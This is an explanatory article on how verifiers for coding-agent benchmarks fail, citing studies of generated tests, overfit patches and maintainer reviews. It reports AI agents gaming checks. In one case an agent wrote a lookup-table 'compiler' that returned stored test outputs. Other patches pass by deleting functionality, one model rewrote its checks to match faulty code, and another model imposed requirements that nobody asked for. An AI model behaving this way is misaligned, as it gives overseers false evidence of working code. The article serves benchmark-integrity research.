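- A library holds 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking that a task may leave unstated. The rules concern what an agent did or said, so Veritas uses them only when the verifier can read the agent's messages. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench it can't.
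- Nine authoring principles tell the model, for example, to check outcomes instead of implementation details, to fail a no-op, and always to deliver a file that loads.

Seven other scaffolds received only a description of the file to write and how the grading software would call it. All eight used the same model, GLM-5.2. Zhang and colleagues screened out tasks whose official verifiers looked unreliable, then compared the generated verifiers' verdicts with the official ones. The SWE-bench submissions were the gold patch, an empty patch, and the gold patch with one added line removed. The Terminal-Bench submissions were the results of running the reference script, running nothing, running a shortened script, and damaging one of the output files.

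### Cohen's kappa

The share of matching verdicts is a misleading measure when most submissions are wrong, because a verifier that rejects everything will usually match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose 40 of 100 submissions are correct. The official verifier passes exactly those 40, and a generated verifier passes 20 of them and no others. The two verifiers agree on 80 submissions, so p_o = 0.8. By chance, both would pass a submission 8% of the time (0.2 × 0.4) and both would fail it 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6), so p_e = 0.56. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.55.

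| Generated verifier | Correct submissions accepted | Wrong submissions accepted | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 60% | 0 |
| Too strict | 20 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 80% | 0.55 |
| Too lenient | 40 of 40 | 20 of 60 | 80% | 0.62 |

Kappa does not show whether a verifier is strict or lenient, so acceptance rates are needed too. Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as wrong, which penalizes a scaffold that fails to produce a working verifier.

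### Results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench

| Scaffold | κ, SWE-bench Verified (138 tasks) | κ, Terminal-Bench (33 tasks) | Reference solutions accepted, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veritas | 0.720 | 0.465 | 45% |
| pi | 0.693 | 0.048 | 39% |
| OpenCode | 0.678 | 0.336 | 36% |
| Codex CLI | 0.599 | 0.387 | 36% |
| Claude Code | 0.557 | 0.238 | 42% |
| Terminus 2 | 0.518 | −0.043 | 30% |
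| Hermes | 0.503 | 0.087 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | 0.396 | 0.022 | 30% |
| Claude Code with Veritas's additions | 0.524 | 0.586 | 52% |

Veritas's small lead over pi on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence that it is the better scaffold. Two runs of Veritas on that benchmark scored 0.720 and 0.741, and Zhang and colleagues had used tasks from the benchmark to develop Veritas. They did not use Terminal-Bench for development, so the larger lead there is better evidence. The advantage also depends on the model. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's Codex CLI scored higher than Veritas on both benchmarks.

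Much of the difference between scaffolds comes from whether they deliver a verifier at all. On Terminal-Bench, pi's verifiers agreed best with the official ones when they gave a verdict, but 67 of the 189 submissions received none. The evidence header also seems to help by increasing the number of submissions that receive a verdict. Without it, the number of SWE-bench submissions that received no verdict from Veritas rose from 15 to 46, while kappa on the rest fell only from 0.807 to 0.779.

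Veritas's verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, or 15 of 33. Missing verdicts explain little of this low rate, since only 7 of the 189 submissions lacked one. The verifiers were much better at recognizing wrong work than correct work, and rejected 97% of the no-ops. Adding Veritas's mechanisms to Claude Code gave an acceptance rate of 52% for reference solutions, the best in the experiment.

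One cause is that models guess answers they cannot determine. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to pick out certain cysteines (a type of amino acid) in six protein sequences, and the official test accepts only the exact answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash, running in Gemini CLI, wrote a guess into the verifier, which then rejected the reference solution. When run in Veritas, the same model wrote a verifier that checked little more than the file format and whether each chosen position held a cysteine.

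That verifier agreed with the official one on all seven test submissions, but it would also accept a well-formed file that named the wrong cysteines, and none of the seven did that. Agreement therefore depends heavily on which submissions the researchers try. For SWE-bench Verified, the only correct submission they tried was the gold patch.

### Correct patches that differ from the reference

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, tried many more. They took 619 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, and collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for them. The official tests passed 27,749 of these and failed the rest. Twelve combinations of model and scaffold then wrote tests for each task, and Lu, Wang and colleagues ran those tests on every patch. Three of the strongest did as follows:

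| Model | Tests fail before the reference patch and pass after it | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every verdict on the task right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |

The last column is a strict standard because each task has about 133 patches on average. A verifier that was right 99% of the time, independently for each patch, would judge all 133 correctly on only 26% of tasks (0.99¹³³ ≈ 0.26). The share of correct patches accepted is a better guide to how such a verifier would score models. GPT-5.6-sol's tests failed to accept half of the correct patches, and on DeepSWE they accepted only 34%.

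Tests that accept the reference patch can still reject other correct patches. GPT-5.6-sol's tests passed the usual check, handling the reference patch correctly, on 59.3% of tasks, but accepted every other correct patch on only 28.6%. So at most about half of the tests that passed the usual check accepted all the correct alternatives.

The tasks are harder than average because Lu, Wang and colleagues removed those for which a panel of models consistently wrote tests that handled the reference patch correctly. DeepSWE also has relatively few correct patches per task, so its figure is less certain.

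### Verifiers that reject everything

Yin and colleagues had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks, using the same scaffold. Of these tasks, 47 came from SWE-bench Verified, and the others required an agent to call tools or change the state of an environment. As in the Veritas experiment, the models had only the information a solver would have. Yin and colleagues then ran the verifiers on a total of 4,993 hidden submissions, including rewritten correct solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to cheat.

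The verifiers accepted 21% to 70% of correct submissions and rejected 79% to 96% of wrong ones, depending on the model. On the coding tasks, the best model, Kimi K3, accepted 80% of correct submissions and rejected 98% of wrong ones. GPT-5.1 rejected 94% of wrong patches but accepted none of the correct ones, so a high rejection rate alone doesn't show that a verifier can tell correct patches from wrong ones.

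Most of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every submission for their task. For the nine models with detailed records, such verifiers accounted for 88% to 96% of false rejections. One of these verifiers, written by GPT-6-astra for a Django bug, rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`. The task didn't forbid such edits, and the reference patch makes one. The model had tested its verifier on a correct patch of its own, but that patch edited a different file. More tests on wrong patches would not have exposed the mistake, because the verifier was supposed to reject those anyway.

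In one set of 222 verifiers written by GPT-6-astra, 76 rejected every correct submission. Benchmark authors normally have a reference solution, and running it once through a verifier exposes this failure. Of the other 146 verifiers, 123 (84%) accepted every correct submission.

That is far better than the result for GPT-5.6-sol on SWEPatchTest, but the test was easier. Most of the correct variants in VerifierBench differ from the reference only in form, while the patches in SWEPatchTest came from agents that had solved the task. VerifierBench is also not fully independent of Veritas, since three names appear on both papers. Yin and colleagues had to drop all 37 Terminal-Bench tasks because the official verifiers were faulty, so their results do not cover that kind of task.

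### Showing the model a working solution

A task author could give the model the reference solution while it writes the verifier. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this arrangement on 291 tasks from 13 Python repositories. In each task, an agent receives one requirement, the repository and a working implementation, then writes checks and the inputs to run them on. The checks should accept the working implementation and at least one valid alternative, and reject an implementation that breaks the requirement in a way the original tests miss.

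The best of four agents, OpenCode with GLM-5.3, did all of this on 62.9% of tasks, and the worst did so on 45.0%. The agents rejected a valid implementation on 15% to 27% of tasks.

Zhong and colleagues then repeated 100 of the tasks but showed the agents the faulty implementation instead. Although the agents were told in both runs to treat the written requirement as the standard, the share of tasks that each agent got right fell by 19 to 31 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 fell from 52% to 21%. When its checks rejected the code it had been shown, it usually treated the checks as wrong and changed them. GPT-5.6-sol usually treated the code as wrong and still detected most violations, but it also added requirements of its own and rejected the valid original on 29% of tasks.

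A verifier can therefore repeat a reference solution's mistakes even when nobody uses the solution's output as the expected answer. It seems safer to have the model write the verifier without seeing the solution and then test the verifier on it, though Zhong and colleagues did not compare the two approaches. Their valid alternative solutions differ from the original only in code that the requirement does not constrain, so solutions with a different design might produce more false rejections than the study found.

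### When the official verifier is wrong

The Veritas, VerifierBench and SWEPatchTest studies all use official verifiers to label submissions as correct or incorrect. Some of these labels are still wrong after screening.

An issue in the web server Caddy describes a change to let the `default_bind` setting accept several network addresses. The official tests require the addresses in a particular order, which the issue doesn't mention. GPT-5.6-sol's test ignored the order and accepted a patch that the official tests had rejected, which counted as a mistake. The same test also required an error when the setting was empty, which was a real fault because the issue doesn't require that either.

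Official tests can also be too lenient. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines a Django task about `flush()`, a method that should send any waiting text to the output at once. The official test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again, and then checks whether the underlying output was ever flushed. Qwen3-Coder wrote a patch that passes this test by flushing on every write, but leaves the `flush()` method itself useless. A generated verifier that correctly rejected the patch would lose credit for disagreeing with the official test.

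Suppose that 50 of 100 submissions are correct, and that the official verifier accepts all 50 and 10 of the wrong ones. A perfect verifier would have a kappa of 0.8 with the official one, while a verifier that made the same 10 mistakes would have a kappa of 1. A model that memorized the official tests in training might write a verifier that repeats their mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.2 may have seen the public benchmarks. A fairer comparison would have people judge a sample of the verifiers' disagreements against the prompt.

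However, faults in the official verifiers are unlikely to explain most of the false rejections. Generated verifiers often reject even the reference solution, and in the cases that Yin and colleagues traced, they did so because they imposed conditions that were not in the task.

### Who should write the verifier

A benchmark author can write the verifier by hand, have a model write it and a person review it, or write it by hand and have a model look for faults. None of these studies compares the three approaches directly, but their results suggest where each is useful.

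Having a model write the verifier makes the most sense for large training sets, where a team can discard every verifier that rejects the reference solution or accepts a no-op. On Terminal-Bench, this filter would have discarded more than half of Veritas's verifiers. The remaining tasks would probably be skewed toward work that is easy to check. A reviewer should trace every check in the remaining verifiers to the prompt or the environment, and test each verifier on a correct solution that differs from the reference.

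For a benchmark of a hundred tasks, it seems better to have a person write the verifier and a model look for faults in it. Zhang and colleagues found that official verifiers more often err by accepting wrong work, while generated verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct work, so a model is likely to notice faults that a human author misses. The model's mistakes also do less harm in this role, because a false report only wastes a reviewer's time, while a bad check in a verifier affects every score. The model can supply a submission that demonstrates each suspected fault, and the author can run it. Zhang and colleagues tested 70 suspected faults this way in Agents' Last Exam and confirmed 36.

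Such a model will still miss some problems. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to look for conflicts between a task's tests and its stated intent. The tool reported nine of 22 real conflicts that people had already verified, eight of them with a proof checked by the software Lean. Even when such a tool reports no conflicts, an author still has to test the verifier on submissions known to be right or wrong.

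## Wrong and incomplete solutions that pass output tests

A verifier runs a program on a few inputs, but users run it on many more. For example, a program with ten on-off settings might answer yes or no for each of the 1,024 combinations. If the tests cover 100 combinations, 2⁹²⁴ different sets of answers pass them all, and only one of those sets is correct for every combination. When the input is text or a folder of files, there are infinitely many possible inputs, so no finite list of expected outputs can determine what a program does on the untested ones.

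The extreme case is a lookup table, a program that stores the expected answer to every test and returns nonsense for any other input. Hiding the tests from the model makes such a table hard to build, but a program with an unintentional bug can still pass if it happens to give the right answer on every test input.

The backup task can have this problem too. Suppose the program let users label their archives, so that a folder could contain both `backup-20200103-120000.tar.gz` and `albums-20200104-120000.tar.gz`. The date and time in the name still determine an archive's age. Two submissions sort the archives in different ways before deleting the ones at the front of the list:

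```python
sorted(archives, key=lambda p: p.name)         # by the whole name
sorted(archives, key=lambda p: p.name[-22:])   # by the date and time
```

The first submission puts `albums` before `backup` whatever the dates are, so with `--keep 2` it deletes the newest of the old archives. But every archive name in the verifier's test folder begins with `backup-`, so sorting by name gives the same order as sorting by date, and both submissions pass. A reference solution with the same mistake would also pass.

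Adding the `albums` archive to the folder exposes the error. A test input is useful when the correct rule and a likely wrong rule give different results on it. The verifier already tests file timestamps this way.

### Patches that remove the problem instead of fixing it

Researchers in automated program repair met this problem before language models wrote patches. Their tools changed faulty code, ran the project's tests and kept any change that passed them all. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, found that many of the passing patches just removed functionality. If a feature crashes and no other test uses it, deleting the feature stops the crash and all the tests pass. Researchers call a patch that passes its tests *plausible*, whether or not it is correct, and say that a plausible but wrong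 patch *overfits* the tests.

Patches from language models can overfit in the same way. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a bug in SymPy. With automatic evaluation switched off, creating the point (1, 2) raised the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate is imaginary. The reference patch corrects the check for imaginary numbers. The coding tool CodeStory wrote a patch that skips the check whenever evaluation is off. This removes the error and passes the official tests, but the program now accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates.

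### What the tests leave unchecked

Some tests never use the feature the prompt asks for. In a SWE-Bench Pro task from flipt, the model has to add a cache, but the hidden tests cover only the cache's error handling. `setJSON` should store a value and `getJSON` should retrieve it, but Dan and colleagues point out that a submission passes even if `setJSON` does nothing and `getJSON` always returns false. A test that stored a value and read it back would reject this submission.

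Dan and colleagues identified insufficient tests as the main fault in 34 tasks. They discarded 33 because their engineers did not write new tests, and repaired the other by adding one assertion.

The Django patch that leaves `flush()` useless passes the official tests for a similar reason, and Gao found that it also breaks something that used to work. It flushes after every write, so it raises an error when the output object supports writing but not flushing.

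Other tests check only totals. The verifier for a task in Agents' Last Exam that involves processing customer transactions compares five aggregate counts. Zhang and colleagues found that it gives full marks to a program that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer". Moving a transaction from one customer to another doesn't change the number of transactions or the sum of their amounts, so the verifier has to compare individual records to catch this error. Another verifier in the same benchmark scores a list of genes but doesn't deduct points for wrong entries.

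A percentage threshold is also a poor pass criterion when a single failure proves a program faulty, because the program can still pass. Liu and colleagues tested programs that turn a description of a circuit into a network of logic gates, and gave full marks to those that got at least 90% of the cases right. With 13 circuits, 12 correct ones were enough (12/13 ≈ 92%), even though the checker had proved the remaining circuit wrong.

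Gaps are hardest to notice in tests that never require the intended method. Liu and colleagues also asked models to write a fluid-flow simulator, which normally divides space into a grid and solves differential equations on it. One 134-line program has no grid and instead evaluates exact formulas printed in the specification. The verifier also required the divergence, a measure of whether fluid appears or disappears in the simulated flow, and the program always reports zero. After Liu and colleagues renamed one of its output fields, the program passed every check.

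They withdrew their earlier claim that the exact checks showed the models had written genuine solvers. The three strongest models had written genuine solvers, but their scores could not show this.

For a flow that has an exact solution, a formula is better than a simulation. But if the prompt asks for a program that can also handle flows that have none, passing a program that only uses formulas is a false acceptance. The task author should then include a flow without an exact solution in the tests and compare the result with an established simulator's. The verifier should also calculate the divergence from the submitted flow, since the program's own figure is not evidence.

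### Removing parts of DeepSWE's reference solutions

These cases show that gaps exist, but not how common they are. Zhang and colleagues searched systematically for gaps in DeepSWE, whose verifiers they consider the strongest of those they examined. For each of 106 tasks, they removed one hunk (a block of neighboring changed lines) at a time from the reference patch and graded what was left. On 36 tasks (34%), at least one of the shortened patches still received full marks.

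They also removed single lines from patches, and on 50 tasks a patch with a line missing still passed every test. But on at least 18 of those tasks the missing line was a comment or documentation, so they disregarded this figure.

This result and Datacurve's audit, in which DeepSWE's verifiers wrongly accepted only 0.3% of rollouts, can both be right. Zhang and colleagues counted tasks whose tests have a gap, whether or not any model would leave out the untested part of the solution. Datacurve counted rollouts, so a gap affected its figure only if a model made the corresponding mistake. For example, if models omitted an untested part in 1% of their rollouts on the 36 tasks, and made no other undetected mistakes, false acceptances would make up 0.34% of all rollouts.

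The deletion test still limits what one can conclude from Datacurve's figure. The low rate of false acceptance reflects only the mistakes that ten model configurations made. A different model could make more of the mistakes that the tests miss, especially one trained against similar verifiers. Datacurve's judge may also have missed some omissions, as Yao and colleagues' much higher figure suggests.

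The 34% also needs careful interpretation, because large patches have many hunks. If every patch had 20 hunks and each hunk had a 2% chance of being untested, about 33% of tasks would have at least one untested hunk (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33). The figure could therefore be this high even if the tests covered nearly all of the requested behavior.

Removing a hunk doesn't necessarily break a requirement either, because the hunk might contain only documentation or an optimization that the prompt never asked for. Zhang and colleagues count every shortened DeepSWE patch as incomplete because a hunk was removed. On Terminal-Bench, they checked by hand and found that 34 of the 44 altered solutions that passed the tests still met every requirement. Without a similar check of the DeepSWE hunks against the prompts, 36 is best read as the number of tasks that need a closer look.

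### Other official verifiers

The same audit covered five more benchmarks. Its methods varied, so the results below don't rank the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What Zhang and colleagues tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | Submissions designed to expose suspected faults | 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong submission or rejected a correct one |
| τ²-bench | The reference solution with a step missing or a value changed | 33 of 146 tasks rejected a no-op but accepted at least one near-miss |
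| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | A shortened reference script or a damaged output file | 6 of 33 tasks accepted a wrong result |
| TB-Science (scientific work) | The same | 3 of 39 tasks accepted a wrong result |
| MCP-Atlas (graded by a language model) | The same answer graded twice | 72 of 500 tasks changed their verdict |

On the 33 τ²-bench tasks, the verifiers caught an average of 53% of the near-misses, so an agent that skipped one required step would pass about half the time. In Agents' Last Exam, a second model tried and failed to refute 158 suspected faults. Of those 158, 91 would make the verifier too lenient and 29 would make it too strict. Most of the 158 remain unconfirmed because nobody ran a submission that demonstrated them.

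Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their own benchmark, where 24 of 28 faults caused correct work to be rejected and only two caused wrong work to be accepted. This may be partly because people investigate surprising failures, while a wrong submission that passes looks like a success. An author who reads only the failed runs will therefore find mostly false rejections, however many false acceptances there are.

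### Wrong patches among SWE-bench's passes

Three studies examined patches that coding agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed its tests.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. Wang and colleagues took patches from three tools (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) that had passed those tests, and ran all the other test files in each repository as well. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. The projects' developers had already written these tests, so running them is probably the easiest improvement for anyone who makes tasks from pull requests.

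They then looked for wrong patches that no existing test catches. Their tool, PatchDiff, finds functions that call the changed code and shows a language model both the submission and the reference patch. The model tries to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches.

Wang and colleagues then inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6% were certainly wrong, as mentioned earlier. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, which would make the tools' scores about six points too high. This estimate is rough because the 28.6% comes from only 77 patches and has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

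In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests from the issue, the repository and the existing tests. Two of the researchers reviewed every case where a submission and the reference patch gave different results. They found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Of the 584 passing patches that agents had submitted for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong.

Yu, Zhu and colleagues also examined SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. One of its tasks is to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data. The official test has values missing from both the x and y data. A patch by an IBM agent removes missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if their lengths then differ. The patch passes the official test but fails when only x has a missing value.

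Yu, Zhu and colleagues report 345 wrong patches across both sets of tasks. Weak tests explain only some of them, because SWE-bench's grading software had also misread some of the test logs. Correcting this alone exposed 79 of the 169 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified. Correcting for both the misread logs and the weak tests changed 11 of 45 positions on that benchmark's leaderboard.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched much more aggressively for incorrect patches that pass the tests, using 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code that the reference patch affects, including lines that earlier tests had not run. It then wrote nearly correct patches that still pass the official tests, and added tests to reject them.

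A test can run a line of code without checking its result. The first tests GPT-5 wrote failed previously passing patches on 190 tasks. Tests aimed at lines that had not yet run raised this number only to 198, while tests based on near-misses raised it to 251.

Yu, Cao and colleagues also ran UTBoost's tests on the same patches:

| Added tests | Tasks on which a passing patch now fails | Passing patches rejected |
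|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 of 500 | 105 (1.0%) |
| SWE-ABS | 251 of 500 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The twentyfold difference shows how much the number of wrong patches found depends on the search. A study that finds few may have used weak tests. With the SWE-ABS tests, the top agent's score falls from 78.8% to 62.2%, putting it in fifth place, while the second-placed agent falls from 77.4% to 65.4% and takes the lead. The rate of falsely accepted patches evidently differs between these agents.

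A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best agent's score was 33 points lower than on SWE-bench Verified. The added tests reduced scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Features that work only on their own

A large program can also fail because its parts don't work together, even if each part passes its own tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole program, from a small JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agent can see and run one set of tests, which checks each feature separately. A second, hidden set uses those features together, as a user might. The reference solution passes both sets, and the specification says that users will combine the features.

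Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden ones. In one database task, a program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. It could join two tables and group rows, but each feature had separate code. When a query joined two tables and grouped the result, the grouping code couldn't find the columns the join had added.

Another task was to write a C compiler. An agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, the lookup table described at the start of this section. Its "compiler" recognizes each of these programs and returns the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

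The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software running the agent selected the version with the highest score on the visible tests, which was the useless one.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap". An agent can have a gap without cheating, because the hidden tests are harder and it may honestly try but fail to combine the features. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. A third set of tests that checked single features on new inputs could help distinguish cheating from honest failure, since the lookup table would fail it and the database program would probably pass.

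The gap tends to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, though size explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21). One likely reason is that the number of feature combinations grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs and 100 features form 4,950, so an author cannot test them all and has to choose the ones users are likely to need.

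Showing agents tests that combine features did not reliably narrow the gap. It shrank from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. The hidden tests are also finite, so even a program with no gap may fail on combinations that neither the visible nor the hidden tests include.

### When the added tests reject correct code

Some of the added tests are themselves wrong because they enforce details of the reference patch, which GPT-5 had seen when it wrote them. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their tests by hand and found this problem in those for 53 of the 500 tasks.

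They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. If we leave out all 53 tasks instead, the remaining tests still reject 1,683 of the 11,041 patches (15.2%), so unfair tests of the kind they recognized can't account for most of the rejections.

They may not have recognized every unfair test. Their main example is the Django task django-10973. According to their summary, the issue is a request to pass database passwords to PostgreSQL through an environment variable. The reference patch first converts the password to text, and an added test uses a password that isn't text, such as a whole number. This test rejects 25 patches that had passed. But their summary doesn't mention such passwords, so the test may enforce an extra precaution in the reference patch rather than a requirement.

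Yu, Cao and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error. Logic errors made up 47% and incomplete fixes 35%. They had no category for correct patches, so the breakdown can't show how often the tests rejected correct patches.

Wang and colleagues' approach is slower but less likely to mislabel a correct patch, because a person compares each difference with the issue before calling the patch wrong. Their estimate of 11% comes from different agents and a small sample, so it neither confirms nor refutes the higher figures. Still, both studies suggest that roughly 10% or more of passing patches did not do what the issue asked.

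The formula from the first section helps to decide whether to add an imperfect test. If two models have the same false rejection rate a and the same false acceptance rate b, the measured difference between them is 1 − a − b times the true difference. New tests therefore increase the measured difference if they lower b by more than they raise a. For example, if they lower b from 20% to 5% and raise a from 0% to 5%, the factor rises from 0.8 to 0.9.

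For a strong model, however, false rejections affect the score itself more. If 90% of its submissions are correct, each one-point increase in a lowers the score by 0.9 points, while each one-point decrease in b lowers it by only 0.1.

Someone writing a new task can often avoid this trade-off by changing the prompt. For example, if a test checks that Django accepts a whole number as a password, adding a sentence to the prompt that states this requirement makes the test fair.

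## Code qualities that output tests cannot measure

An author can expose the `albums` mistake by adding one file to the test folder, but other faults stay hidden however many files the author adds. Suppose a submission to the backup task deletes old archives until N − 1 are left, then writes the new one. A programmer might sensibly choose this order because a nearly full disk may have no space for an extra archive. The command leaves the same files as the reference solution for every folder and every valid N, unless an old archive has a date in the future.

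The two programs differ only while they run. With three old archives and `--keep 1`, the folder contains:

| Moment | Reference solution | Deletes first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the command | Three old archives | Three old archives |
| While it writes the new archive | Three old archives and part of the new one | Part of the new archive |
| After the command | The new archive | The new archive |

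If the power fails at the middle stage, the reference solution leaves three good backups, while the other program leaves none. The prompt rules out the other program's approach, because it tells the command to delete old archives after writing the new one. But the verifier checks the folder only after the command has finished, so it can't detect the order of the steps.

### Faults that appear only when something goes wrong

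To see the order, a test has to interrupt the command. The file-size limit suggested earlier for incomplete archives can do this:

```python
def limit_file_size():
    resource.setrlimit(resource.RLIMIT_FSIZE, (100_000, 100_000))

def test_failed_write(tmp_path):
    src, dest = tmp_path / "src", tmp_path / "dest"
    src.mkdir()
    dest.mkdir()
    (src / "big.bin").write_bytes(os.urandom(1_000_000))
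    for name, data in OLD.items():
        (dest / name).write_bytes(data)
    subprocess.run(["backup", "--keep", "1", src, dest],
                   preexec_fn=limit_file_size)
    assert all((dest / name).exists() for name in OLD)
```

The reference solution passes because it stops with an error before deleting anything, while the other program fails because it has already removed all three archives. The test covers only write errors. A program could pass it and still lose data in a power cut, for example by deleting the old archives before the operating system has written the new one from memory to disk.

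Concurrency faults appear only when a second program runs at the right moment. The backup task's reference solution has one. If two `backup` commands with the same destination finish together, both may list the same old archives for deletion. One command deletes them, and the other stops with an error when it calls `unlink` on a file that no longer exists. If this happened once in 1,000 attempts, a test would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of triggering it. An engineer who reads the code can spot the problem quickly and fix it by writing `unlink(missing_ok=True)`.

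Some security faults are ordinary gaps in the tests. Suppose a submission deletes files by passing a command to the shell:

```python
os.system(f"rm {old}")
```

This works in the verifier's test folder, which has a plain name. But the shell treats a semicolon as the end of a command, so if the destination folder is called `x;touch owned;`, the shell runs `touch owned` as a separate command. Somebody who controls the folder's name could put a more harmful command there. The existing tests would catch the bug if the author ran them in a folder with such a name, because the old archives would still be there afterwards.

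Other security faults leave the output looking normal. A website that emails password-reset codes might generate them with Python's `random` module. Each code looks random and resets the right password, but an attacker who sees enough of the module's output can predict what it will produce next. A test that runs the program would have to carry out this attack to expose the fault. A reviewer only has to notice that the code uses `random` instead of `secrets`, the module intended for this purpose.

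Reviewers can miss security vulnerabilities too. Cognition found one in a project's upstream code, so a project's acceptance of a change is weak evidence that the change is secure.

### Two patches that print the same warning

Readability, duplicated code and edits to unrelated files affect how easily the next person can change a program, but not what the program does, even in a crash or under attack. In FrontierCode's `LOG_WARNING` task, for example, a patch can behave correctly and still make later work harder.

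The task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project, and asks for one function to print all its warnings. The function returns a stream, an object to which the caller can send text after the `warning:` prefix. In simplified form, the two solutions for a warning of several lines are:

```cpp
// What the maintainers want
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other tools may reject the result.\n";

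// What Claude Opus 4.8 writes
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other tools may reject the result.\n";
```

Calling `LOG_WARNING()` again for the second line would print the prefix twice, so Opus writes that line directly to `std::cerr`, the C++ name for standard error. As noted earlier, the output is the same either way.

`LOG_WARNING()` exists so that a maintainer can change how warnings are handled with one edit. Suppose a maintainer edits it to send warnings to a file. The first version sends the whole message there, but the second sends only "This removes identifiers" and still shows "Other tools may reject the result" on the user's screen, where nothing explains what the result is.

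A verifier could make that edit itself by replacing the function with one that writes to a file, then rebuild the program, trigger a warning and check that nothing appears on standard error. This would make the weakness visible in the output, and it would be fair to different designs because the prompt specifies the function's name and location. But the author has to foresee the change, and a patch that still works when warnings are sent somewhere new might break when somebody translates them into French.

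Failing Opus's patch is defensible because the prompt calls for all warning logs to go through the function, and a three-line warning is still one warning. The decision is also open to the objection that the prompt describes the messages to replace as `warning: <message>`, and the later lines have no prefix. Stating in the prompt that every line must go through the function would settle the dispute, but it would also spoil the task, which partly tests whether the model understands why the maintainers want the function.

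### Would maintainers merge patches that pass?

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often such objections matter. METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and 2025, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

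The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub and either accepted it or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if maintainers accepted a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score would be 50%.

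After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness towards human work, their scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the scores from the SWE-bench tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. METR also converted the results into the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

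Better tests would have caught some of the problems behind these rejections. The maintainers gave one main reason for each: the patch didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but more of its passing patches had functional faults. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models, a difference that a benchmark would miss if it only ran tests.

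The adjustment is the least certain part of the study. With only 47 human patches, the 68% baseline has a margin of error of about ±13 points, which METR's error bars leave out. A raw rate of 34% would be adjusted to 62% if the true baseline were 55%, and to 42% if it were 81%. The maintainers may also have recognized patches that their own projects had merged. If that made them more lenient, the baseline is too high and the adjusted scores are too low.

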